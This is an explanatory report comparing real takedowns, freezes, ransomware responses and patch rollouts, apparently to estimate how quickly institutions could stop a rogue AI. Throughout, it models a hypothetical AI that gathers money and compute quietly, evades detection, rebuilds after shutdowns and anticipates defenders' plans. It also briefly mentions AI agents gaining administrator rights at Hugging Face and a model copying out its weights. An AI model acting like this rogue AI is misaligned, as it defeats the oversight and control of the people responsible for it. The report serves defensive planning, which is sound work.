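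In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in sanctioning Tornado Cash, because a program that no one can own or change is not property under the sanctions law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, 31 months after adding it, and the program kept running throughout that period.

A rogue AI might raise a similar legal problem, because it is also software and may have no owner who wants to claim it. The ruling does not protect its money, though, because dollars and stablecoins are clearly property. Sanctions on a human helper or front company also would not depend on the AI's legal status.

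| Target | Time to first listing | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Russian central bank | 4 days from the invasion | About half of the reserves immobilised |
| Address from the Ronin theft | 22 days from the theft | Thieves kept moving money |
| Garantex | Almost 2.5 years from its founding | Stayed open for 35 more months, then moved to a successor |
| Tornado Cash | About 3 years from its launch | Kept running; removed from the list after 31 months |

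### When is it better to wait?

An institution that finds one suspicious address can act at once or first look for other addresses with the same owner. An AI company has the same choice when it finds one abusive account.

Waiting to freeze stolen money is usually a mistake, because the money can disappear within hours. The Drift attacker held the USDC for one to three hours, so an investigation of even half a day would have found empty addresses. Waiting did less harm in the example of the AI whose compute doubles every 21 days, because its compute would grow little during a ten-day investigation.

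The savings of an AI that gathers power slowly would probably behave more like its compute. The AI has to keep a reserve for future bills, and it has no reason to move that money every hour as long as it feels safe. An investigator could then take some days to map its addresses. Bitquery's data suggest that such mapping can be useful. Of the money that had left quickly frozen addresses, about $629 million went to other addresses that Tether also froze later, 2.4 times as much as went to all the exchanges Bitquery could identify. Many of these addresses evidently belonged to connected networks, and Tether dealt with them one after another. It might have caught more by freezing them together, but only if it could have seen the connections in time.

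A compromise is to freeze the money that is already moving and quietly watch the rest. The freeze still gives the owner some warning, but in a fast-moving case, investigators who only watch may trace all the money without stopping any of it.

### The cost of freezing the wrong person

Fast freezes block some innocent people's money. Some of the wallets that the issuers blocked after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers, according to *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026). Stolen coins pass through many hands, so someone who sold a car or exchanged currency with a stranger may hold some without knowing it.

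Bitquery found that Tether had eventually released 1,303 addresses, nearly 12% of those it had frozen. These addresses held about $750 million when they were frozen, and only four had ever carried a label linking them to crime. The median owner waited 386 days for release on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. Bitquery treats these people as victims of mistakes. Most of them probably were, but the lack of a criminal label does not prove innocence, and some freezes may have been justified holds that Tether lifted when an investigation ended. The number of mistakes could also be higher than 1,303, because some innocent owners may still be waiting or may have given up, since a lawyer is hard to afford when only $600 is at stake.

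Those who do fight a freeze often get little information from Tether about the reason for it, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. They also have to act quickly because Tether may destroy the coins, as it did with more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025.

Other people lose money by paying USDT into addresses that Tether has frozen. About 29% of the addresses kept receiving payments after the freeze, totaling $918 million. A business that paid a rogue AI for its work could lose money this way even if it did nothing wrong.

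On Ethereum, Circle has frozen 808 addresses and reversed 28% of those freezes, while Tether has frozen 3,068 and reversed 11%. Circle's higher reversal rate could mean that it makes more mistakes despite its legal caution, that its customers have a better way to appeal, or that freezes under court orders end when the cases do. A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a company's freezes are accurate if it seldom reviews them.

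A company that has wrongly frozen its customers' money has reason to hesitate the next time, so wrongful freezes can slow later ones. One way to reduce the harm is to let issuers impose a short emergency hold on suspicion, which would lapse unless a court or an official confirmed it. That would have spared most of the owners who waited 386 days. But the hold would need to be fairly long, or the courts fairly quick. American prosecutors took about four weeks to seek forfeiture of the Binance money, so a one-week hold without an extension would have returned it to the thieves before then.

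## How long does a botnet takedown take, and does it last?

Closing accounts and freezing money would do little to stop an AI that ran on hijacked computers. Someone would have to cut off its control of those computers, as police and security companies do when they take down a botnet. The takedown often lasts a day, but preparing for it can take months or years, and many botnets return.

### How a takedown works

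The malware (malicious software) on a hijacked device regularly contacts a control server for instructions. It often finds the server by looking up a domain, a web address the botnet's operator has registered. If police seize the server or the domain, the device stays infected but receives no new instructions.

Investigators first take the malware apart to see which servers it contacts, then find out which companies host those servers and registered the domains. A court can usually give orders only to companies in its own country, so a botnet with servers in four countries may require orders in all four. Agencies try to carry out the orders on the same day, because an operator who keeps even one control server may use it to direct the infected devices to new servers.

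Defenders often redirect a seized domain to their own server, a technique called sinkholing. The infected devices then contact the defenders, who can count them and ask internet providers to warn the owners. Sometimes the authorities can reach the devices directly. In 2011, the US Justice Department had a nonprofit organisation send a "kill signal" that disabled the Coreflood botnet, according to CyberScoop.

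A botnet with more devices isn't necessarily harder to take down. In May 2026, Dutch authorities acted against a botnet of at least 17 million devices after a security researcher reported it to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). All 200 servers behind it were in the Netherlands, according to NCSC (2026), so the authorities probably needed little help from foreign courts. Police seized several of the servers for their investigation, and the hosting company took the botnet offline, according to Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026).

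Other operations need many countries to act at once. In June 2026, authorities from eight countries spent five days taking down the servers of a malware service, according to *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) by Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Operation Endgame is a series of such takedowns that began in 2024.

### Networks with no central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected devices pass orders to one another, so police have no central server to seize. Sality, a botnet with this design, first appeared in 2003 and lasted 23 years. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and authorities in several countries cut it off from its operator.

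CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that each infected machine kept a list of others and regularly checked whether they still answered. The software accepted any machine that responded correctly, without verifying who ran it. CrowdStrike could therefore join the network and replace the real contacts on the lists with its own machines.

CrowdStrike couldn't do this to every machine at once. It began with the publicly reachable machines that relayed most of the orders. Most of the others were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to make contact during routine checks. Meanwhile, American, Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities acted against domains linked to Sality, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

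The infected machines still run any malware that Sality had already installed. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organisation, is working with internet providers to find the machines and help their owners clean them.

Press accounts can make Sality sound larger than it was. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, writes that it infected more than 11 million devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (2026) reports the 11 million as Europol's count of network addresses, and one device can use many addresses over two decades. Sality had just over a million machines at its peak and about 15,000 by August 2026, so it had already lost almost all of them before the takedown.

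CrowdStrike considers the damage irrecoverable, Kapko reports. One reason to believe this is that Sality spread by attaching itself to files, which left the operator no practical way to update the software and repair its weakness. A peer-to-peer network whose operator could send out updates might have survived the same attack. Officials have not named Sality's operator, who may be free to build a new botnet. Three months is also too short to show that the takedown will last, since another botnet, Emotet, returned after ten months.

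### Why the preparation takes so long

A long wait before a takedown could be due to the technical difficulty of the work, prosecutors' need for evidence, or more urgent work at the agencies. Agencies rarely publish how much of the wait each cause accounts for, but the cases give some indication.

Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that a CrowdStrike researcher called Sality the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever done and said it required extensive reverse-engineering (working out how software functions without its source code). But defenders had used the same type of technique against the botnets GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017, so difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain why Sality kept running for its last decade.

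Low priority probably explains much of this. For the past eight years, Sality was mainly used to replace cryptocurrency addresses that victims copied with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates that this stole at least $150,000 in total, or under $20,000 a year, although Sality also earned money from other malware. An agency choosing between Sality and a ransomware gang would reasonably have picked the gang. Europol supported work against Sality from 2017, but the partners began weekly calls only in the last weeks before the takedown.

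Police need longer to collect evidence when they want to arrest people as well as stop servers. According to *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026), authorities in several countries began investigating the ransomware group KillSec in early 2025 and announced the arrest of its suspected leader on 1 October 2026. By then they had raided eight houses in four countries and seized five servers. Finding and switching off five servers would probably have taken much less than a year and a half, but it would also have warned the suspects.

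The takedown of Aisuru and Kimwolf, two botnets built from routers, cameras and television boxes, is a better guide to an urgent response. Their operators used them for DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and launched a record attack of 29.7 terabits per second in September 2025. The following month, its operators used it to start Kimwolf. By January 2026, Kimwolf had taken over more than two million Android television devices, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*.

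On 2 January, the security company Synthient published the weakness that let Kimwolf spread so quickly. The disclosure slowed the botnet somewhat. On 19 March, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized control servers and domains belonging to both botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad. More than 20 companies and organisations had helped. The government had a strong reason to hurry because the botnets had attacked Defense Department IP addresses, but the takedown still came eleven weeks after Synthient's disclosure.

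Investigators may have spent some of those weeks building cases against the operators. Krebs on Security (2026), a cybercrime news site, identified a Canadian suspect in late February, and the seizures coincided with police action against alleged operators in Canada and Germany. US officials announced no arrests.

| Botnet | First seen | Takedown | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | 2003 | 31 August 2026 | 23 years |
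| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | About 7 years |
| Aisuru | Late 2024 | 19 March 2026 | About 16 months |
| Kimwolf | October 2025 | 19 March 2026 | About 5 months |

Governments that recognised a rogue AI would presumably give it high priority, and they could act before they had enough evidence to convict anyone. They would still have to identify the machines it was using and obtain legal orders abroad. Judging by the Kimwolf takedown, this could take weeks even with many companies helping, though officials might be quicker if they skipped the criminal case.

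Seizing Kimwolf's servers did not repair the devices it had infected. Krebs on Security reports that, before the takedown, several other botnets had already copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices. Someone else could therefore take over the devices even if Kimwolf's operators never returned.

### How TrickBot and Emotet revived each other

TrickBot was one of the world's largest botnets, and its Russian-speaking operators used it to infect victims with ransomware. In autumn 2020, US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking unit, attacked TrickBot's servers. Microsoft separately obtained a court order against the botnet's American infrastructure and announced the action on 12 October. By that evening, all the American servers named in the order were offline. Microsoft also reported progress against servers abroad but gave no details.

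Three days later, Intel 471 reported that TrickBot had resumed normal operations, according to SecurityWeek's *TrickBot Botnet Survives Takedown Attempt*. Its operators had added fifteen server addresses to one of its configuration files. The botnet may not have fully recovered, because Alex Holden, whose company also tracked TrickBot, was seeing hundreds of new infections a day instead of thousands. CyberScoop says the takedown's organisers never expected to destroy the botnet. They mainly wanted to weaken it during the American election season, so its survival doesn't show that they failed.

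TrickBot had help from another botnet, Emotet, whose operators sold access to infected computers. On 14 October, two days after Microsoft's announcement, Emotet began installing TrickBot on its victims' machines.

Emotet's own takedown, in January 2021, was more thorough. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) describes how authorities from eight countries took over its control servers and used them to send infected devices an update that would remove Emotet on a set date. Ukrainian police arrested two people who ran its servers. Other malware distributors temporarily took over Emotet's business.

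Emotet stayed offline for about ten months. In November 2021, TrickBot began installing Emotet on computers TrickBot controlled, and Emotet's operators used those computers to rebuild their network. In the first half of 2022, researchers at the software company VMware counted nine waves of Emotet attacks on its customers.

Each botnet had in effect been a backup for the other. The authorities might have kept Emotet down for longer if they had also removed TrickBot, or arrested the people behind it. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 Germany was still looking for seven people it suspected of belonging to the group that spread TrickBot.

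In July 2022, Microsoft disabled macros (small programs inside documents) that Emotet had relied on to infect computers. The botnet disappeared in May 2023, returned briefly a few weeks later and then disappeared again, with no sign of a revival by January 2024. These dates come from a Recorded Future analysis summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Takedowns Show Progress, But Fight Against Cybercrime Not Over*.

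| Target | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | American servers disabled, October 2020 | Active again within 3 days |
| Emotet | Servers taken over, malware removed, two arrests, January 2021 | Back after about 10 months, gone by mid-2023 |
| Pirated Cobalt Strike | Servers targeted, March 2023 | Back to its earlier level after a month |
| QakBot | FBI-led takedown, August 2023 | Limited return |

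Emotet's takedown reached the infected devices, the servers and some of the staff, which probably helps explain why it lasted much longer than TrickBot's. Cobalt Strike recovered quickly because many separate criminals used it and each could set up a new server. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Microsoft's change to macros also contributed to Emotet's decline.

### Forty-eight attack services seized at once

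The most detailed evidence on regrowth comes from booters, websites that carry out DDoS attacks for a few dollars a month. Many of their customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Booters are not botnets, but botnets can supply the traffic for their attacks.

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. On 5 May 2023, police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of the seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of the researchers had helped the police prepare, which could have biased them towards finding success, but most of the lasting effects they report are small.

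The researchers had visited 207 booters every Monday to record how many attacks each one advertised. After the seizures, visitors to a seized domain reached a page run by the researchers, which logged 20.7 million events. To find booters that had returned, the researchers watched their channels on the messaging app Telegram for new addresses. They also used free estimates of visits to 94 domains from Similarweb, an analytics company, and checked them against their own logs. They analysed 1,704 forum posts and more than 34,000 chat messages to see how customers and operators reacted.

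#### Back online within two days

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean time to return | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |

The higher rate of return in May may reflect who the operators were rather than less effective seizures. Nine of the eleven had already come back once, so they were among the most determined. They had also become quicker at the technical work. Once they had a new domain, they typically needed only two hours, which suggests they spent most of the 42 hours waiting or deciding what to do. Some operators in the study held off for a few days to assess the situation.

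Most of the returning booters used nearly the same name as before, but their new domains received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Many customers probably couldn't find them. Three quarters of the visitors to the seized sites tried only one of them, a major directory of booters had closed, and booters were disappearing from search results.

#### Attacks down for six weeks

To measure the attacks themselves, the researchers used four datasets covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from decoy servers that attackers try to use, and one came from the booters' own statistics. The fourth came from the network company Netscout, whose customers report attacks on their networks. The Netscout row below covers only attacks that use UDP, a simple internet protocol popular with booters.

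| Dataset | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Drop in the count | Drop estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy servers) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot (decoy servers) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own statistics | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the drop as 20–40%. Their statistical model predicts the weekly number of attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then estimates how far the seizures changed it. A coefficient of *b* for the seizures means they multiplied the expected number of attacks by *e*^*b*. For Hopscotch, *b* was −0.499, a factor of 0.61, or 39% fewer attacks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 62% fewer attacks.

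The seizures may also have reduced attacks by less than these figures suggest, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. In the Hopscotch data, the same model finds a 37% drop at Christmas 2021, when police made no comparable seizures. The AmpPot data show no such drop that year, so the season probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

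Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and in the Hopscotch data they rose above their earlier level. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. New, smaller booters made up for much of what the others had lost.

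The market therefore recovered even though many of the businesses did not. A rogue AI would be more like one of the businesses, because it would gain nothing if a competitor took its place. But losing visitors would hurt it only if it had customers who needed to find it again. If it only needed working servers, the more relevant figure is the one or two days that operators took to get back online. It might take longer than they did if it had to find new GPUs.

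### Three malware operations in 2015–16

Some kinds of takedown may last longer than others. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) followed three malware operations that authorities targeted in late 2015. They used records of 81.5 million file downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, covering one day a week for a year. For each operation, they counted the servers and domains spreading the malware before and after the takedown.

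| Malware | Action | Servers and domains spreading it |
|---|---|---|
| Dridex | Sinkholing, October to December 2015 | Increased until the end of February 2016, then declined |
| Dorkbot | Sinkholing and seizure, December 2015 | Fell sharply, but had been erratic beforehand |
| Upatre | Seizure and arrests at a partner operation, Dyre, November 2015 | Fell for about six weeks; domains increased again from April 2016 |

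The two operations hit by seizures shrank at first, while the one that was only sinkholed grew. This fits an earlier study that Ife and colleagues cite, in which Edwards and others (2015) found that most takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks and that those involving seizures lasted longest.

However, Dridex is weak evidence against sinkholing. Its operators had plenty of warning, because one of them had been under arrest since the summer and British police had already sinkholed some of their servers. The operators may have expanded in response, or switched to servers the authorities did not know about. The sinkholing may also have targeted the servers that controlled infected devices, while the study counted the servers that spread the malware.

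Upatre changed how it spread during its later growth. It had spread mostly through ordinary email services, but from April 2016 it relied more on newly created domains and a file-sharing site. The researchers suggest that the operators may have been adapting to the takedown. Police using their original map of Upatre's network would have missed much of the new one.

### Do takedowns fail, or do they wear operators down?

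Jason Passwaters of Intel 471 argued after the TrickBot action that operators learn where their weaknesses are from an incomplete takedown. The booter study gives this some support, since by May 2023 operators were setting up new sites faster and fewer of their domains were under American control. Recorded Future also detected 36,022 malicious servers in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, although better detection could explain some of the increase.

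Recorded Future nevertheless concludes that takedowns create useful "friction". Operators have to spend time and money on rebuilding, and other setbacks may then shut them down, as probably happened to Emotet. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the booter researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, likewise argues that defenders should keep disrupting booters instead of expecting to eliminate them for good. Even a temporary drop in attacks spares some victims.

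Distrust among users adds to the disruption a takedown causes. Around the time of the December seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters that showed warnings to people who registered. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months and few after that, but forum users began warning one another that any new booter might be a trap. Nearly half of the booters seized in December never returned. One operator advertised his code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work.

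The evidence fits the second reading better, provided that the defenders keep going. The two rounds of booter seizures were 142 days apart, more than three times as long as the market took to recover, so the effect of the first had worn off well before the second. Operation Endgame had a similar gap between actions. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that Europol and nine countries took down three more malware networks about five months after the June action. Arrests can make a takedown last longer. Spanish police arrested the alleged operator of the Kelihos botnet in 2017, and the botnet had not returned by October 2020.

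Much of this pressure works because operators are people, who can go to prison or find safer work. A rogue AI's human helpers might give up for the same reasons, but the AI itself would have less reason to stop, especially if it needed the machines to keep itself running. It would therefore probably behave more like the booter operators who returned within two days than like those who quit.

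## How fast do institutions react to ransomware and urgent software flaws?

Police can usually choose when to take down a botnet, but a company that finds a ransom note on its screens or learns of a dangerous flaw in its web server has to react immediately, often unprepared. Such cases are a better guide to the first hours of a rogue-AI emergency, although many of the intruders had been inside the systems for days or weeks before anyone reacted.

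### Two weeks unnoticed

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its detection "dwell time". Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for clients, publishes dwell-time figures every year. Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in routers and similar devices, where security software typically detects little.

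The median was 122 days for spies and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The IT workers are probably the closest human comparison to an AI that gathers money slowly, because they earn wages and do nothing that would make a victim complain. If an AI doubled its compute every 21 days, as in the invented case of the stolen payment card, it would grow by about 60% in 14 days and to 56 times its original size in 122 days.

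A long stay also makes the clean-up harder. Kutscher reports that intruders using one type of malware stayed for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy is to keep activity logs for only 90. Investigators then can't see how the intruders got in, so they may miss other machines or accounts the intruders control.

In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim found the first evidence itself. In the rest, the victim heard from an outsider, such as the police or a security company, or from the attackers, who have to announce themselves to collect a ransom. A rogue AI trying to stay hidden would not alert its victims with a ransom demand.

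These figures come from Mandiant's investigations, so they describe organisations that knew about a break-in and called in specialists. They leave out intrusions that security software stopped within minutes, which would lower the median, and those nobody has found, which would raise it. By this standard, OpenAI's eight days and Hugging Face's two in July were not unusually slow.

### Half an hour to the next machine

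CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intruders, measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access until they move onto another system. Among criminals, the average in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the average was 65% faster than the year before, and that one intruder began copying data within four minutes of getting in.

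The average includes only intruders who reached a second system, so it makes criminals look faster than they are overall. CrowdStrike also profits from alarming numbers. The trend is still believable because Mandiant found a similar one with a different measure. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and handing access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

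A team that takes an hour to read an alert will therefore often be too late to confine the intruder to one machine. It may still be in time to prevent most of the damage, as it would have been at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents took nearly 13 hours to gain administrator rights.

### Colonial Pipeline and the value of priority

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 29 April 2021, members of the ransomware group DarkSide entered its network with a stolen password. Nobody noticed until an employee found a ransom note eight days later, shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May.

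The staff then acted fast, shutting down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10 a.m. The attackers had locked business computers and were not known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but the staff shut it down as a precaution because they couldn't be sure how far the intruders had got. The shutdown led drivers to empty petrol stations across the south-eastern United States.

Colonial called the FBI that morning and paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, the next day. It restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May. On 7 June, 30 days after the payment, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 of the coins, or 85%. They were worth only about $2.3 million because bitcoin's price had fallen.

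Thirty days is fast for a ransomware case. The KillSec case took about a year and a half, and most victims who pay a ransom never recover the money. Colonial's case had White House attention, and a newly formed Justice Department task force handled the seizure. The FBI had also been investigating DarkSide since the previous year, so some of the work was done before the 30 days began. A rogue AI would probably get the same priority only after somebody had recognised it as rogue.

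About a week after the attack, and before the seizure, DarkSide told its partners that it had lost access to its servers and some of its money and was closing. Many researchers believe that its members returned under the name BlackMatter that July.

### How WannaCry stopped in seven hours

WannaCry was ransomware that spread between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. It began spreading at about 07:44 UTC on Friday 12 May 2017. Europol estimated that weekend that it had hit 200,000 victims in 150 countries. In England, it disrupted about a third of National Health Service hospital trusts.

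Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, examined a copy of the ransomware that afternoon and saw that it tried to contact a long, meaningless domain that nobody had registered. He bought the domain for about $11, intending to count the infected machines that contacted it, and it went live at about 15:03 UTC. The ransomware turned out to quit if the domain answered, so new infections dropped sharply, a little over seven hours after the outbreak began.

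Hutchins did not know that registering the domain would stop the outbreak, so the result owed a lot to luck. WannaCry's creators could have left out the check, registered the domain themselves or made the check harder to satisfy. But it also helped that Hutchins routinely registered such domains as part of his job and was watching on the right day. When new versions appeared over the following days, other researchers registered the domains those versions checked.

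Nobody could fix the underlying problem in seven hours. Microsoft had released a patch (a software update that repairs a flaw) in March, 59 days before the outbreak, but hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked it. On 27 June, more than six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya malware used the same flaw among other methods. NotPetya had no domain that someone could register to stop it, and it caused billions of dollars in damage.

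A rogue AI might also have a weakness that one alert researcher could exploit, as Sality did. But defenders can't plan on finding one within hours, and an AI that could rewrite its own software might fix it after the first attempt. The WannaCry outbreak slowed seven months before the US and British governments formally blamed North Korea for it.

### LockBit returned in five days

LockBit was the world's most active ransomware group when police acted against it in February 2024. It lent its software to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of their ransoms. Eurojust had opened a case at France's request in April 2022, so the preparation took at least 22 months.

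On 19 February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and agencies from eight other countries took over LockBit's website. They also took down 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people. LockBit had a new website five days later.

The group recovered more slowly than its website. LockBit padded the new site with old victims, which made the recovery look stronger than it was. The police had obtained its list of affiliates and greeted them by name when they logged in. The National Crime Agency reported that by May 2024 the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The agency was judging its own operation, but Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

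After this decline, LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025 and began attacking organisations again. Its alleged leader, whom the authorities named in May 2024, lives in Russia and remained free.

LockBit's new website is a poor measure of its strength, as a rogue AI's reappearance on a few servers after a shutdown would be. It would be better to measure how much compute and income the AI had regained. But much of LockBit's loss came from affiliates who no longer trusted it, and an AI that did its own work would not depend on affiliates.

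### An emergency for 70% of websites

In October 2026, thousands of organisations had to respond at the same time to a warning about PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. Researchers had found two flaws in it, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password.

PHP's developers first saw signs of the flaw in 2024, during a security audit. They knew of no way to exploit it, and every possible fix risked breaking other software. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the work stalled repeatedly over months because the security team had few people and decided by consensus.

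On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, which used AI in its research, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw. The repair then became the foundation's top priority and required changes to about 200 files (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The developers told only a limited group, including the biggest web hosts, and planned to publish the fix on 22 October.

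| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw privately |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the patches |
| 45 minutes after the announcement | Cloudflare has counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks |
| 2 hours after the announcement | The count reaches hundreds of thousands |
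| 22 October | The count reaches millions |
| 26 October | Reports confirm successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers |

EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the release time, and Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) gives the attack counts. Cloudflare filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

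The developers released the patches about 23 hours after the leak, but the work was already almost finished, so the 23 hours measure how fast they could bring forward a release. The 71 days from the private report to the patches are a better measure of how long a difficult repair takes, even with people working through weekends. Without a leak to hurry them, the developers were slower to release a fix for another flaw. It became public two days after the emergency patches, and the fix was due on 19 November, about four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The updates published that day also repaired an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

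#### Closing the doors first

Many organisations protected themselves by going offline. Constantin reports that Japanese banks and airlines suspended services, and Censys' *PHP2Shell* notes that government agencies across Europe took down websites as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily restricted access to their sites. An organisation can do this within minutes, before it knows whether its servers are vulnerable.

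In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, by the afternoon of 26 October there were still no public reports of mass break-ins, and Unit 42 had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. The researcher who recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers had set up those servers to be easy targets.

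That record doesn't prove that the precautions were unnecessary, since attackers could not break into sites that were offline or already patched. The flaws also turned out to be harder to exploit than officials had expected. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said it had prepared for much faster attackers. But one security researcher told CNBC that his team had built a working attack in less than a day.

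#### Who had patched, and when

Organisations that knew what software they were running responded quickly. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) describes securing more than 300 websites within 24 hours, helped by an existing list of which server ran which version of PHP. The post also advertises the tool that kept the list, but it is plausible that the list helped. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the patch.

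The slowest sites may never patch. Before the emergency, the internet-scanning company Censys examined about 316,500 sites that ran the publishing software WordPress and showed their PHP version. Censys reports in *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* that only 30% had a current PHP patch and over 20% ran a version that had received no regular support since November 2022. For such old versions, PHP published only minimal source-code fixes, which a typical site owner would struggle to install. Arghire (2026) also noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers ran outdated versions. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that much of the internet was still vulnerable on 30 October, nine days after the release.

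An earlier case gives a rough idea of how much the fastest companies can achieve. In spring 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, which web hosts use to manage their customers' sites. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* reports that several groups appear to have used the flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure. The number of hijacked addresses attacking others then fell by 92%, from 44,000 on 30 April to 3,540 on 3 May, according to webhosting.today (2026), which attributes the drop to patching by the major providers. These counts could have missed hijacked machines that weren't visibly attacking others.

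Responses to a worldwide warning about a rogue AI might follow a similar pattern, with large hosting companies acting within a day or so and small ones taking months or ignoring it. The small companies' delays would matter less if the AI needed many GPUs, because large companies own most of them. Acting on the warning would also be harder than patching. Installing a patch is the same task for everyone, and an operator can check that it worked, but a host would have to find the rogue AI among thousands of paying customers.

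Secrecy is also hard to maintain. The PHP developers kept the details within a small circle for ten weeks, and Whittaker credits this with preventing many break-ins. But someone attempted an attack four days before the patches came out, having either stolen the details or found the flaw independently. If coordinating hosts against a rogue AI takes weeks, the AI will probably learn of the plan before they act.

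### What reporting deadlines can do

Laws in the United States and the European Union require many companies to report serious incidents. Most deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident or decides that it is serious enough to report.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Essential services and many digital companies, including cloud providers | First warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; fuller report within 72 hours |
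| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | The same, for flaws under attack and severe incidents |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights |
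| US bank regulators' rule | Banks | Within 36 hours of determining that an incident is serious |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Companies listed on the stock market | Within 4 business days of deciding that an incident matters to investors |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

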